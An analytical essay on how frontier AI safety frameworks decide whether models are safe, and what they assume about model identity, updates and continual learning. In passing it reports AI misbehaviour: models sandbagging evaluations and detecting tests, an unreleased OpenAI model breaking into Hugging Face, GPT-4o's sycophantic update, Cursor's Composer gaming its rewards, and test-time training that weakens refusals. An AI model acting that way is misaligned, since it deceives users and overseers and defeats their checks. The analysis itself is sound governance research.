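# What frontier AI safety frameworks assume about the systems they govern

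## How safety frameworks reach a decision, and what that reasoning takes for granted

In a frontier AI safety framework, an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks cover large-scale dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks on well-defended targets, AI research that runs faster than people can supervise it, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers handle problems such as biased answers and bad medical advice under other policies.

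Most frameworks rest on a conditional rule. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must put certain protections in place before people outside the company can use it. If the developer finds no such ability, it may release the model without those protections.

### Where the frameworks came from

In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR with the proposal. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and attached to each a package of protections called an AI Safety Level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached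 the next level. OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta by early 2025.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised governments they would publish safety frameworks. By the end of 2025, METR counted twelve companies with one, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but GovAI describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European rules. Its threshold for harm, a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, is much lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

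Anthropic has loosened its original promise to delay. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide list on its own. It cites a collective action problem, arguing that if a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic still makes firm promises to delay in narrower cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

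### The documents in force

Four developers' texts show how the reasoning works in 2026. Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is at version 3.1, dated 17 April. On 8 April, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta announced its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of what it used to call its Frontier AI Framework. OpenAI has two texts. When OpenAI (2026) introduced the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, it said that the Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025, "remains the foundation" of its approach.

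OpenAI is rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that an upcoming model called Astra might reach OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that by OpenAI's own account the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI's wording is milder in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where the company says that it will "evolve" the framework and needs a broader approach that builds on it. OpenAI still used the existing thresholds to classify Astra on 1 September.

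### Weights, scaffolds and agents

A model, in the narrow sense, is a very large set of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights in stages. A long first run on enormous amounts of data produces most of the model's general ability, and post-training then adjusts the same weights so that the model follows instructions, reasons at length or refuses certain requests. Developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. Anyone who holds the weights can also use them to make further models, called derivatives. Fine-tuning continues the training on new material, distillation trains a second model to imitate the first, and compression shrinks a model so that it needs fewer computing resources to run.

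Most people use a model through a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools such as a web browser, a memory, repeated attempts at a problem, or a team of copies to share the work. A model in a scaffold that pursues a task through many steps with little human direction is an agent. A developer can change the scaffold a great deal while keeping the same underlying model. Meta did so with Muse Spark Contemplating, which adds the coordination of several agents to its Muse Spark model at the moment of use. Meta assessed the combination separately in its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* and found that it stayed within the same risk thresholds as Muse Spark.

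A model is deployed externally when people outside the company use it, and internally when the developer's own staff and systems use it. Internal use may include writing the code for the next model.

### From test to release

Google describes the sequence in the most detail. It starts with threat modelling, before any testing. Staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then write down the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for each. Google calls this set a Critical Capability Level, its name for a capability threshold. Since April 2026 Google has also had Tracked Capability Levels, which mark the point where a model could cause significant but not severe harm.

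For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches Google's critical level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at a severe scale. OpenAI's "High" threshold is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold concerns help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. All three thresholds depend on what a person could accomplish with the model's help. No developer can measure that directly without letting someone try to build a weapon, so each relies on proxy tests.

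Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations as part of an assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It looks for results that cross an alert threshold set a little below the critical level. Since an attacker may work harder than a tester, the testers try to draw out the model's best performance (known as elicitation) by giving it suitable scaffolding and extra computing time. If the model turns out to be below every critical level, it needs no further protections under the framework and Google can release it.

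If the model has reached a misuse level, Google applies security and deployment measures. Security measures guard the weights against theft and tampering. Deployment measures limit what users can get out of the model, for instance through trained refusals, monitoring and identity checks. Google then assesses the remaining risk. For a model at a critical level, it also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is now acceptable. An internal governance body decides whether to release the model, and Google can reconsider that decision based on what it learns from monitoring afterwards.

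Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) gives a short example of how a developer reaches a release decision. Before mitigations, the model reached the "high risk" threshold, though not for loss of control, where its capabilities stayed at "moderate or lower". Meta then built and validated protections that, by its assessment, reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" in every domain. It "therefore" released the model, a decision that depends on a great deal of implicit reasoning.

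The other two developers vary the pattern. OpenAI has a second, higher threshold called Critical, which requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. It first placed a model at that level in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic still pairs thresholds with protections, but instead of fixing a list of controls in advance, it now asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is contained. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report that covers its models together.

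### Six premises

None of these companies writes out its reasoning as an argument with premises, but the premises can still be identified. A framework implicitly assumes something if its conclusion would not follow without it. For example, an inspector who certifies a lift for a year assumes that nobody will replace the cable with a weaker one during that time. The certification depends on this assumption even if the certificate doesn't mention cables and the inspector knows that people replace them, because inspecting the current cable doesn't show that the lift would be safe with a weaker one.

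A safety framework uses evaluators' tests of a particular configuration on a particular day to support the claim that the system people are using now is acceptably safe. This inference relies on the following premises.

1. There is one identifiable model, and the rules can tell a new model from an old one.
2. The model and its copies stay as tested until the next assessment.
3. Capability belongs to the model, so a test with good tools and enough effort sets a bound on what users will get out of it.
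4. Tests reveal that capability.
5. Risk begins at a decision called deployment.
6. Assessors can judge risk one model at a time, by what the model lets people do.

Conclusion: the running system is acceptably safe.

Safety frameworks need an identifiable model because their verdicts are about models. Google declares "a model" acceptable, but in its glossary a model can be a single checkpoint or a whole family of checkpoints that share a foundational training run. A verdict reached on one checkpoint can cover the next only if there are rules for when a change is big enough to require a new assessment.

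Between assessments, the last result has to remain true, both of the copy on the developer's servers and of any copy that somebody has stolen or fine-tuned. Google acknowledges part of this problem when it cites the possible removal of safeguards as a reason to protect the weights from release and unauthorized modification.

Another problem is that evaluators test a model with one or a few sets of tools, while users will bring thousands. One remedy is to equip the model very well in the test and treat the result as a ceiling. Meta does roughly this, setting its risk thresholds with "maximum elicitation in mind" to capture "the upper bound of risk" for the deployment it plans. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, by contrast, treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. If OpenAI is right, a low score is much weaker evidence of safety than the conditional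 rule requires.

Tests could miss a capability that a model has, either because the evaluators lack time or skill or because the model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI refers to such underperformance as sandbagging, and its Preparedness Framework calls for elicitation methods that overcome it or, failing that, a conservative estimate of the model's true capabilities. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always meet its own standard on misaligned AI, partly because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

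Deployment determines when some requirements apply. Google requires its full assessment before the first external deployment, and it requires deployment measures against misuse only for external use. This timing is reasonable if little can go wrong before release. The frameworks make exceptions, such as OpenAI's Critical threshold and Google's extra rules for high-risk internal uses. Axios reported that the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased at the time, so protection before release depends heavily on these exceptions.

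Finally, the thresholds for misuse measure uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a given model than without it. This measure suits a lone novice with a chatbot better than a thousand agents working on a shared project or a user who combines models from several companies. It also leaves out propensity, which is what a system tends to do of its own accord rather than what it can do. The frameworks have since expanded beyond misuse. Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, Meta treats loss of control as a risk domain, and Google tracks whether a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation to undermine human control. The premise describes the older, misuse-based core of the frameworks better than these additions.

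The conclusion also assumes that the developer has thought of the right dangers, that its staff apply the rules honestly, and that any safeguards hold up against attack. The six assumptions above concern the AI system itself, and the conclusion would still depend on them even if these other three held.

### A model below every threshold

One rule in Google's framework depends on all six assumptions. If an assessment indicates that a model has reached neither a critical nor a tracked capability level, Google will deem its risk acceptable for further development and deployment. Google explains that such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the harmful scenarios.

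The rule is a clearer example than the rules for more dangerous models because it doesn't involve safeguards. The safety judgment for a model below the threshold depends entirely on what the model cannot do, while the judgment for a model above it depends partly on refusals and monitoring.

The reasoning is logically sound. Google defined a critical level as the minimal set of capabilities that severe harm would require, at least along the main paths it could foresee. A model that lacks a necessary capability cannot complete the path. But an assessment shows only something like "this checkpoint, with these tools, did not succeed at these tasks", which is a weaker claim than "the model lacks the capability".

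Suppose a checkpoint fails evaluators' hacking tasks in March and the company releases it. By June, a customer has connected it to a better scaffold than the evaluators had. Calling the customer's system safe in June assumes that tests reveal capability, so the failures in March reflected a real inability. It also assumes that capability belongs to the model, so the March tests already set an upper limit on it and the better scaffold adds nothing decisive.

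If the company post-trained the model again in April, the March result covers the new version only if the rules correctly class it as the same model. If it did not, the result still holds only if the model has stayed the same, including any copy the customer has fine-tuned. The rule also clears the model for "further development", so staff might have been using it as a research agent since before the March test. That leaves the argument intact only if risk begins at deployment. The customer may also be running several hundred copies alongside another company's model, a situation that an assessment of one model at a time would not have examined.

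The test in March supports the claim about June only if all of these assumptions hold. If one does not, the system may still be safe, but the framework no longer gives a reason to think so.

Google does not treat the rule as a proof. It writes that the model "should" lack the capabilities, it monitors models after release, and it says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. A premise can also be useful without being strictly true. Structural engineers calculate as if a steel beam will keep its strength, although steel rusts and fatigues, so they add a margin and inspect the beam later. The approximation works as long as the error stays smaller than the margin, and engineers have long experience of how fast steel deteriorates.

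AI developers use margins too. Google sets its alert thresholds early because a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. But developers lack long experience to base these margins on. Anthropic's first policy specified a sixfold buffer and required testers to spend 1% of compute on elicitation. The company replaced both with more general requirements in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer to keep between current models and a threshold.

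An approximation is also easier to trust when its user states where it fails. Similarly, when OpenAI accepts a model's risks under its Frontier Governance Framework, it documents the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold.

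## What counts as one model and when it becomes a new one

When a developer post-trains a model it has already tested, it has to decide whether the new version needs its own assessment. It can ask whether the new version is still the same model, or whether the change was big enough to make the earlier result unreliable. The frameworks and the laws use both approaches, sometimes in the same paragraph. The choice matters because a new model normally gets a full assessment, while an updated version gets one only if somebody judges the update to be significant.

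### One training run, many versions

Google has the most explicit definition. It counts two checkpoints as one model when their basic abilities "stem primarily from the same foundational training run". By this definition, a model is still the same model after a year of post-training. The definition therefore determines which versions are initially presumed safe.

The word "primarily" in Google's definition was easier to apply when the first training run produced nearly all of a model's capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning "can unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm". Suppose a base model fails every hard hacking task in a test, and its post-trained successor passes half of them. One could credit the first run, which supplied the knowledge, or the later training, which made the knowledge usable. Google's definition doesn't settle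 which is right, but a wrong answer does limited damage because Google also checks new versions of existing models.

European regulators draw the boundary in much the same place. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the EU's AI Act. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes the operative words: a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises what follows: whatever the original developer does to the model after that, before or after release and including fine-tuning, is "never a new model". (Outside companies that modify someone else's model face a separate test based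 on computing power.)

This definition serves a different purpose from Google's. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations in total is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. If every round of post-training produced a legally separate model, a developer could argue that the latest one used little computing power and fell below the threshold. The lifecycle rule prevents this. The drawback is that "the model" now refers to something that keeps changing, so a developer's statement that it has evaluated the model could refer to a version that nobody has used for a year.

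### What sets off a new assessment

Google counts a later version of a model as a "substantial modification" if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risk. Staff usually check for this when a round of post-training ends. They look at the version's origin, size, modality (whether it handles text, images and so on) and scores on general benchmarks, and they may run lighter versions of the early warning evaluations. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI researcher, says these checks are new in the April 2026 version of the framework and that the revised text makes it easier to see when Google reassesses a model.

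OpenAI gets by without a definition of sameness. Its Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. (A Safeguards Report is OpenAI's internal account of the protections around a deployment.) OpenAI gives examples of what this covers:

- every frontier model it plans to release
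- any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, including significant agents that only its own staff use
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it or download its weights
- "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

A definition based on training runs would miss the third example. Even if the weights are unchanged, OpenAI may have to do a new assessment because users can now do things with them that the old assessment did not consider. OpenAI relaxes the rule for models that it fine-tunes or distils from a model below its High threshold.

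Meta says it will publish a new preparedness report when it releases a model "pre-trained from scratch". It will also publish one for a significant update that takes substantially more computing power than the total used for "the last model version with a published preparedness report", or that crosses a risk threshold. Significant changes that materially increase dangerous capabilities also require a new report. Meta's examples include new tools, agent scaffolding and the ability to handle images or control robots. Meta can test models internally more often than it publishes these reports.

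Meta needs the capability trigger as well as the one for computing power. The European Commission uses training compute as a measure because developers can estimate it easily, but calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reported cases in which institutions fine-tuned openly available models on fairly small datasets and quickly changed what the models could do. The fine-tuning used far less than a third of the original training compute, which is the EU's threshold for outside modifiers. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from a law-firm blog, but it agrees with what OpenAI wrote about reasoning.

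Anthropic once used numerical thresholds to decide when a model needed a comprehensive assessment. Its October 2024 policy called for one when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last model assessed this way, or when six months of fine-tuning and other post-training gains had accumulated. Effective compute combines raw computing power with the efficiency of the training methods, so tripling both increases it ninefold. The six-month limit covered improvements that Anthropic could not yet measure well enough to convert into effective compute.

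In version 3.4, Anthropic uses a qualitative standard instead. Between its regular Risk Reports, it will publish an analysis of any model it releases and judges to be "significantly more capable" than "all models for which we have publicly analyzed risks" of the relevant kinds.

### "Substantially modified" in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a phrase close to Google's. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer must publish a transparency report before it releases an entirely new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law leaves companies to decide which modifications qualify, but *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer's published framework to cover how the developer determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

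Google's two-part test seems to answer that instruction. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company names as its compliance document for the Californian law, doesn't use the words "substantially modified". The closest passage says that OpenAI will update a model's safety report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined", for example because further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities. OpenAI wrote that passage for models subject to the EU's AI Act. It would work for California too, but OpenAI doesn't say that it applies there.

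Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework rather than in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announced the framework and proposed a federal rule that would require developers to update a model's published documentation "if models are substantially modified". Use of this phrase is spreading, but there is no agreed definition of it.

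### Two points at a time

Words such as "material" and "significant" describe a difference between two versions, so a rule that uses them must also specify which two versions to compare. Suppose a developer assesses a checkpoint that scores 60 on a test of dangerous capability. Each later update adds 2 points, and the developer considers a gain of 5 points or more material.

| Version | Score | Gain over previous version | Gain over last assessed checkpoint |
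|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed checkpoint | 60 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 62 | 2 | 2 |
| Update 2 | 64 | 2 | 4 |
| Update 3 | 66 | 2 | 6 (new assessment) |
| Update 4 | 68 | 2 | 2 |
| Update 5 | 70 | 2 | 4 |
| Update 6 | 72 | 2 | 6 (new assessment) |

If the developer compares each update with the previous version, the gain is always 2 points, below the 5-point threshold, so no update triggers a new assessment. After ten updates the model scores 80, but the only assessment on file is of a model that scored 60, and the gap grows with each further update. If the developer instead compares each update with the last checkpoint it assessed, the third update triggers an assessment, and the model's score of 66 becomes the new baseline. Every version in use therefore scores less than 5 points above an assessed one.

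Google's framework uses the safer comparison, measuring change "relative to the last checkpoint subject to a critical capability assessment". The other half of its test also helps. If an update gains 6 points but Google decides that this doesn't threaten its reasons for accepting the risk, it does no full assessment, so the baseline stays the same and the gains continue to add up. The glossary's example of a material increase does refer to the previous version: a model reaches a critical level "that the previous version of the model had not reached". This doesn't let a series of small gains go uncounted, because a critical level is fixed and an update that crosses it counts however small its own gain. But someone has to detect the crossing, and Google says only that it "may" run the lighter tests that would reveal it.

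The choice of test matters too. A model that already scores 97 out of 100 cannot gain another 5 points, whatever it has learned.

The other texts are less clear about the baseline. The general rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't need one, since it depends on whether a deployment might reach a fixed threshold, not on how far it has moved. The framework's example about incremental updates is weaker. OpenAI doesn't say what an "unexpectedly significant" increase is relative to, and a steady gain of 2 points per update is neither unexpected nor, taken singly, significant. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework asks whether capabilities have materially changed "since the last update". In context, that most naturally means the last update to the safety report, which would again be the safer comparison.

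Meta compares a model's computing power with that of the last version that had a published report, so small additions accumulate. But a separate clause says that models with "non-material" modifications are "presumed to inherit the same risk threshold as the underlying model". If the underlying model is the one Meta last reported on, this is harmless. But the term could also mean the previous version, in which case update 1 inherits its rating from the assessed checkpoint, update 2 inherits from update 1, and so on for any number of updates. Meta is stricter about trials on a limited share of users, known as A/B tests. It promises a preliminary assessment before any trial of a version that is reasonably likely to be more capable in a catastrophic risk area than earlier trials or releases. It sets no minimum size for the increase, so small steps also count.

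Anthropic's baseline is the set of all models whose risks it has publicly analysed, and a system card (the document a developer publishes with a new model) can count as such an analysis. If every small update came with a card arguing that the model is much like the last one, so the earlier conclusions still apply, each card would raise the baseline for the next update. The conclusions would then be only as reliable as the cards, though a thorough Risk Report would end this reliance on earlier conclusions. SB 53 refers to a modified version "of an existing frontier model" and leaves the choice of baseline to whoever writes the framework.

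### Same name, different behaviour

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users found the new version sycophantic. It flattered them, praised bad plans and encouraged their anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and the product was called GPT-4o throughout. OpenAI later said that results from its offline tests and small user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy.

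This update would hardly matter under the current rules. It came from the same foundational training run, so it would be the same model under both Google's definition and the EU's. Nothing suggests that it brought GPT-4o closer to helping with a bioweapon, so it would not have met the capability triggers of OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic either. A developer could call it "substantially modified" under SB 53, since the phrase doesn't mention capability, but would have to choose that reading.

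This result is reasonable for mass-casualty risks, since a chatbot becoming too flattering is no reason to rerun a virology evaluation. The episode is more troubling as evidence that a routine update can greatly shift a model's propensities while the usual measurements look fine, because developers now also make safety judgments that depend on propensities.

Google's test for a substantial modification could miss a change that undermines one of those judgments. When a model has enough stealth and situational awareness to reach a tracked level, Google can still accept it on the grounds that it is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. If another round of post-training made the model more inclined to deceive its overseers but left its abilities unchanged, that reason would no longer hold. Yet the change would not count as a substantial modification, because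 the test requires an increase in capability or performance as well as a weakened justification. Google's periodic risk assessments of models at this level may take propensities into account, so the next one could reveal the problem. Meta's broader rule would catch the change sooner, at least on paper, because Meta promptly updates a report after any change in circumstances that "materially alters our previous risk assessment", whether or not the model has become more capable.

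### One name, several models

A product name can also cover more than one model at once. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the name referred to a fast model, a slower model that reasoned at length, and a router that chose between them for each request. OpenAI continued to train the router on data such as when users switched models manually. The GPT-5 system card reported on the component models separately, and OpenAI treated the reasoning model as High capability in biology and chemistry.

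When a product routes requests among several models, assessing each model is a sensible approach. For any single request, the product can't give a more capable answer than the best of those models would have given. If the most capable model is acceptable with its safeguards in place, the product should be acceptable too.

That argument works only if the safeguards hold whichever model handles a request. If the developer has put its strictest monitoring on the reasoning model alone, a change to the router could let dangerous requests bypass that monitoring, even though neither model's weights have changed. Testing each model alone would also miss what happens when a long conversation passes from one model to the other and back. Test results become harder to interpret too, because an outside tester who reports a score for "GPT-5" may have measured mostly the fast model one week and mostly the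 reasoning model the next.

Definitions based on training runs are of little use for a router, because it is not a version of either model. Rules based on deployment are more useful. A redesigned router could fall under OpenAI's clause on significant changes in deployment conditions, and Meta's mention of new "workflows" might also cover it. Both depend on someone noticing that a change in how models are connected raises a safety question.

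### Who decides what is material

A defender of the frameworks could reply that most of this worry about identity is unnecessary, because a version rule only needs to catch the changes that matter for risk. Developers ship updates constantly (some systems change daily), and almost none of these updates affect whether a novice could build a weapon. The rule doesn't need to track every change or settle what makes two checkpoints "the same".

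This reply is right about identity. OpenAI's general rule shows that a framework can work without defining a model, and Google's definition would do little harm if its test for later versions worked well. But all the difficulty then lies in deciding what counts as "material", which is a demanding judgment to make.

To judge whether a change is material, reviewers first have to know why the developer cleared the previous version. If the developer cleared it because it failed certain hacking tasks, any change that might help it pass them is material. If the developer cleared it because it refused to attempt them, an update that weakens refusals is material even if it adds no new capability. Reviewers can't tell these cases apart from a change log and a benchmark score, so they need the original reasoning in writing, with its weak points marked.

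The reviewer must decide whether a version needs testing, but often can't know whether its dangerous capabilities have changed without testing it. Google uses quick checks to decide when to run more extensive ones. This can work if the quick checks detect changes in dangerous capabilities. An update that adds a large body of virology papers to the training data could make a model much more useful to someone growing a pathogen without changing its average score in mathematics and coding. A reviewer who relied on general benchmarks would then see no reason to test further. Running a short test in every risk domain on every version would be safer than the optional tests Google describes.

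The reviewer also needs some idea of how large a change has to be to count as significant. None of the four developers' current criteria for a significant update gives a number, which is understandable, since nobody knows how many points on a hacking test separate a harmless model from a dangerous one. But a developer can set a trigger for reassessment without knowing that, because an unnecessary reassessment only takes some staff time and perhaps delays a release. It could start with a low number, accept a fair number of false alarms and revise the number later. The main pressure against a low number is the pace of releases. OpenAI says it now deploys better models "more often than ever" and wants automated evaluations that can keep up.

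Finally, the person judging usually works for the company that wants to release the update. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. Frontier Risk criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability, and for not explaining who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. California's requirement to publish the criterion helps outsiders hold a company to it, but not by much if the published criterion is just the word "material". Developers could make the judgment much easier to check by publishing, with each update, the checkpoint they compared it with, the difference they found in each risk area and the difference that would have triggered a full assessment.

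## Weights that stay as tested, and systems that keep learning

A developer can compare an update with the last assessed checkpoint only if updates arrive one at a time. Most AI companies have trained a model, tested it, released it under a name and replaced it some months later. The weights stay the same between releases, so test results still apply to them. A few companies now retrain a model on its users' behaviour several times a day. In other products, the weights stay fixed but the agent keeps notes, so it may act differently after a month of use than on the first day.

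### A finished file

Google normally checks for significant changes when a round of post-training ends. If a model trained every night, Google could treat each night as a round and check every morning, or treat the training as one round that never ends and never check. Google manages risk on various checkpoints "as appropriate", both before and after deployment, so its staff could choose the stricter reading. But neither its framework nor Anthropic's policy has a rule for models that learn in use.

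The security rules also suit weights that no longer change. Google's rules protect the weights against theft and unauthorised modification. Anthropic wants developers to show that stolen weights would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely and, at its higher thresholds, to consider unauthorised modification too. But when a model learns from its users, the developer is changing the weights, so the change is authorised even if it makes the model less safe. The most relevant safeguard on Google's list, reviewing training data for signs of tampering, is optional. It would matter more for a model that learns in use, because anyone with an account would be supplying training data.

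When Google's staff judge a model's remaining risk, one factor they could consider is "capability improvements after the risk assessment". But they make that judgment only for models that have reached a capability level. For a model below every level, Google relies on its checks on new versions, its monitoring after release and the margin built into its alert thresholds.

A system can keep learning after release in three ways, and a rule about weights deals with them very differently.

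| Kind of learning | What changes | How long it lasts | Would a rule about weights apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on use | The weights, for everyone using that version | Until later training undoes it | Yes, if the developer treats each update as a version |
| Test-time training | The weights, for one task | Usually until the answer is finished | Only if the rule covers temporary changes, since the stored file stays the same |
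| Memory | Notes, saved tools or a growing conversation | Until somebody deletes them | No |

### Retraining on what users do

Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a great deal of data on which suggestions people accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains Tab's model on this data using reinforcement learning, which gives each of the model's actions a numerical reward and adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely.

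In their simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the user is at least 25% likely to accept it.

This method needs data from the version it is about to improve, so Cursor has to release each version to users before it can calculate the next one. A full cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

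By March 2026 Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards and recalculates all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through its test suites and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The whole process takes about five hours.

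Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. They argue that such tricks are less likely to work on real users than on simulated ones. That seems right for tricks that annoy users, but a user who wants something dangerous would reward a model for providing it.

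Cursor built Composer 2.5, the May 2026 version of its model, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, and it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. Cognition, another coding company, reported in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that it had given a small group of users a checkpoint from a training run that was still under way. A rule that applies when a training run ends would take effect after those users had already received the checkpoint.

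The largest developers have said little about how they would govern a model that learns continually. In 2025 Jackson and colleagues said their own approach was unusual because most providers released a new named model only every few months. OpenAI was a partial exception because it continued to train the GPT-5 router on users' choices, but the router only selects which model answers. The assumption of stable weights therefore fits how most providers have released models better than it fits Cursor's products.

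Researchers are also working on models that do part of their own retraining. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model turns a passage into a list of its implications, or into questions and answers, and is then trained on the results. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a mid-sized open model that diagnosed its own failures and edited its weights during a single conversation, without a training run. The edit made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 problems it had not seen. If this method spreads, a rule that depends on noticing training runs would miss some changes to weights. Checking the stored file might not catch them either, since *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents models that update their weights in sequence without changing "the file they ship".

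### Weights that change for one answer

In test-time training, software adjusts a model's weights to the task at hand. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) explains that the prompt itself can serve as training material, because the model can practice predicting each next word in it. The software runs a few training steps on the prompt or on related examples, and the model answers with the adjusted weights. The software then normally discards the adjustment, so the next user starts from the original weights.

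One use is reading long documents. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model compresses what it reads into its weights instead of looking back over the whole text for each new word. With 128,000 tokens of context, it ran 2.7 times faster than a standard model that does look back.

A developer could not assess every set of weights this produces, because there might be a new set for each question, and each exists only briefly. But it could assess the original weights and the adjustment procedure together by running its safety tests with the adjustment switched on.

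Testing only the original weights could misjudge the safety of a system that keeps learning. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, gave open models 50 harmful requests, ten tries each, and counted the requests that drew at least one unsafe answer. Letting the models train on the request alone raised the average share of such requests from 4% to 17%. The share barely changed for the two largest models, which have 32 and 70 billion weights. That is encouraging for frontier models, though the researchers had not tuned the procedure separately for the large ones.

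### Fixed weights, growing memory

An agent with persistent memory saves information at the end of a task, such as a note about a customer or a summary of what worked. When a later task looks related, the software finds the saved material and adds it to the prompt. Some agents simply read and write text files. An agent can also save skills, such as a small program it wrote for one job and can reuse. Even without saved files, a very long conversation has a similar effect while it lasts, because the model reads the earlier exchanges before each reply.

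None of this changes the weights. A developer could find that the running model's weights are identical to those it assessed, and the agent could still behave differently than it did during the assessment.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant in a medical practice that stores notes on one patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, when a second diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant finds the first patient's records and includes details from them in its reply, even though nobody attacked the system and each step worked as designed.

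Saved tools can cause trouble in the same way. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents a harmless task in which they might write a tool, followed by a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Sometimes the tool was flawed, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

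### How well safety training lasts

Several experiments have tested whether a model's trained refusals survive further learning.

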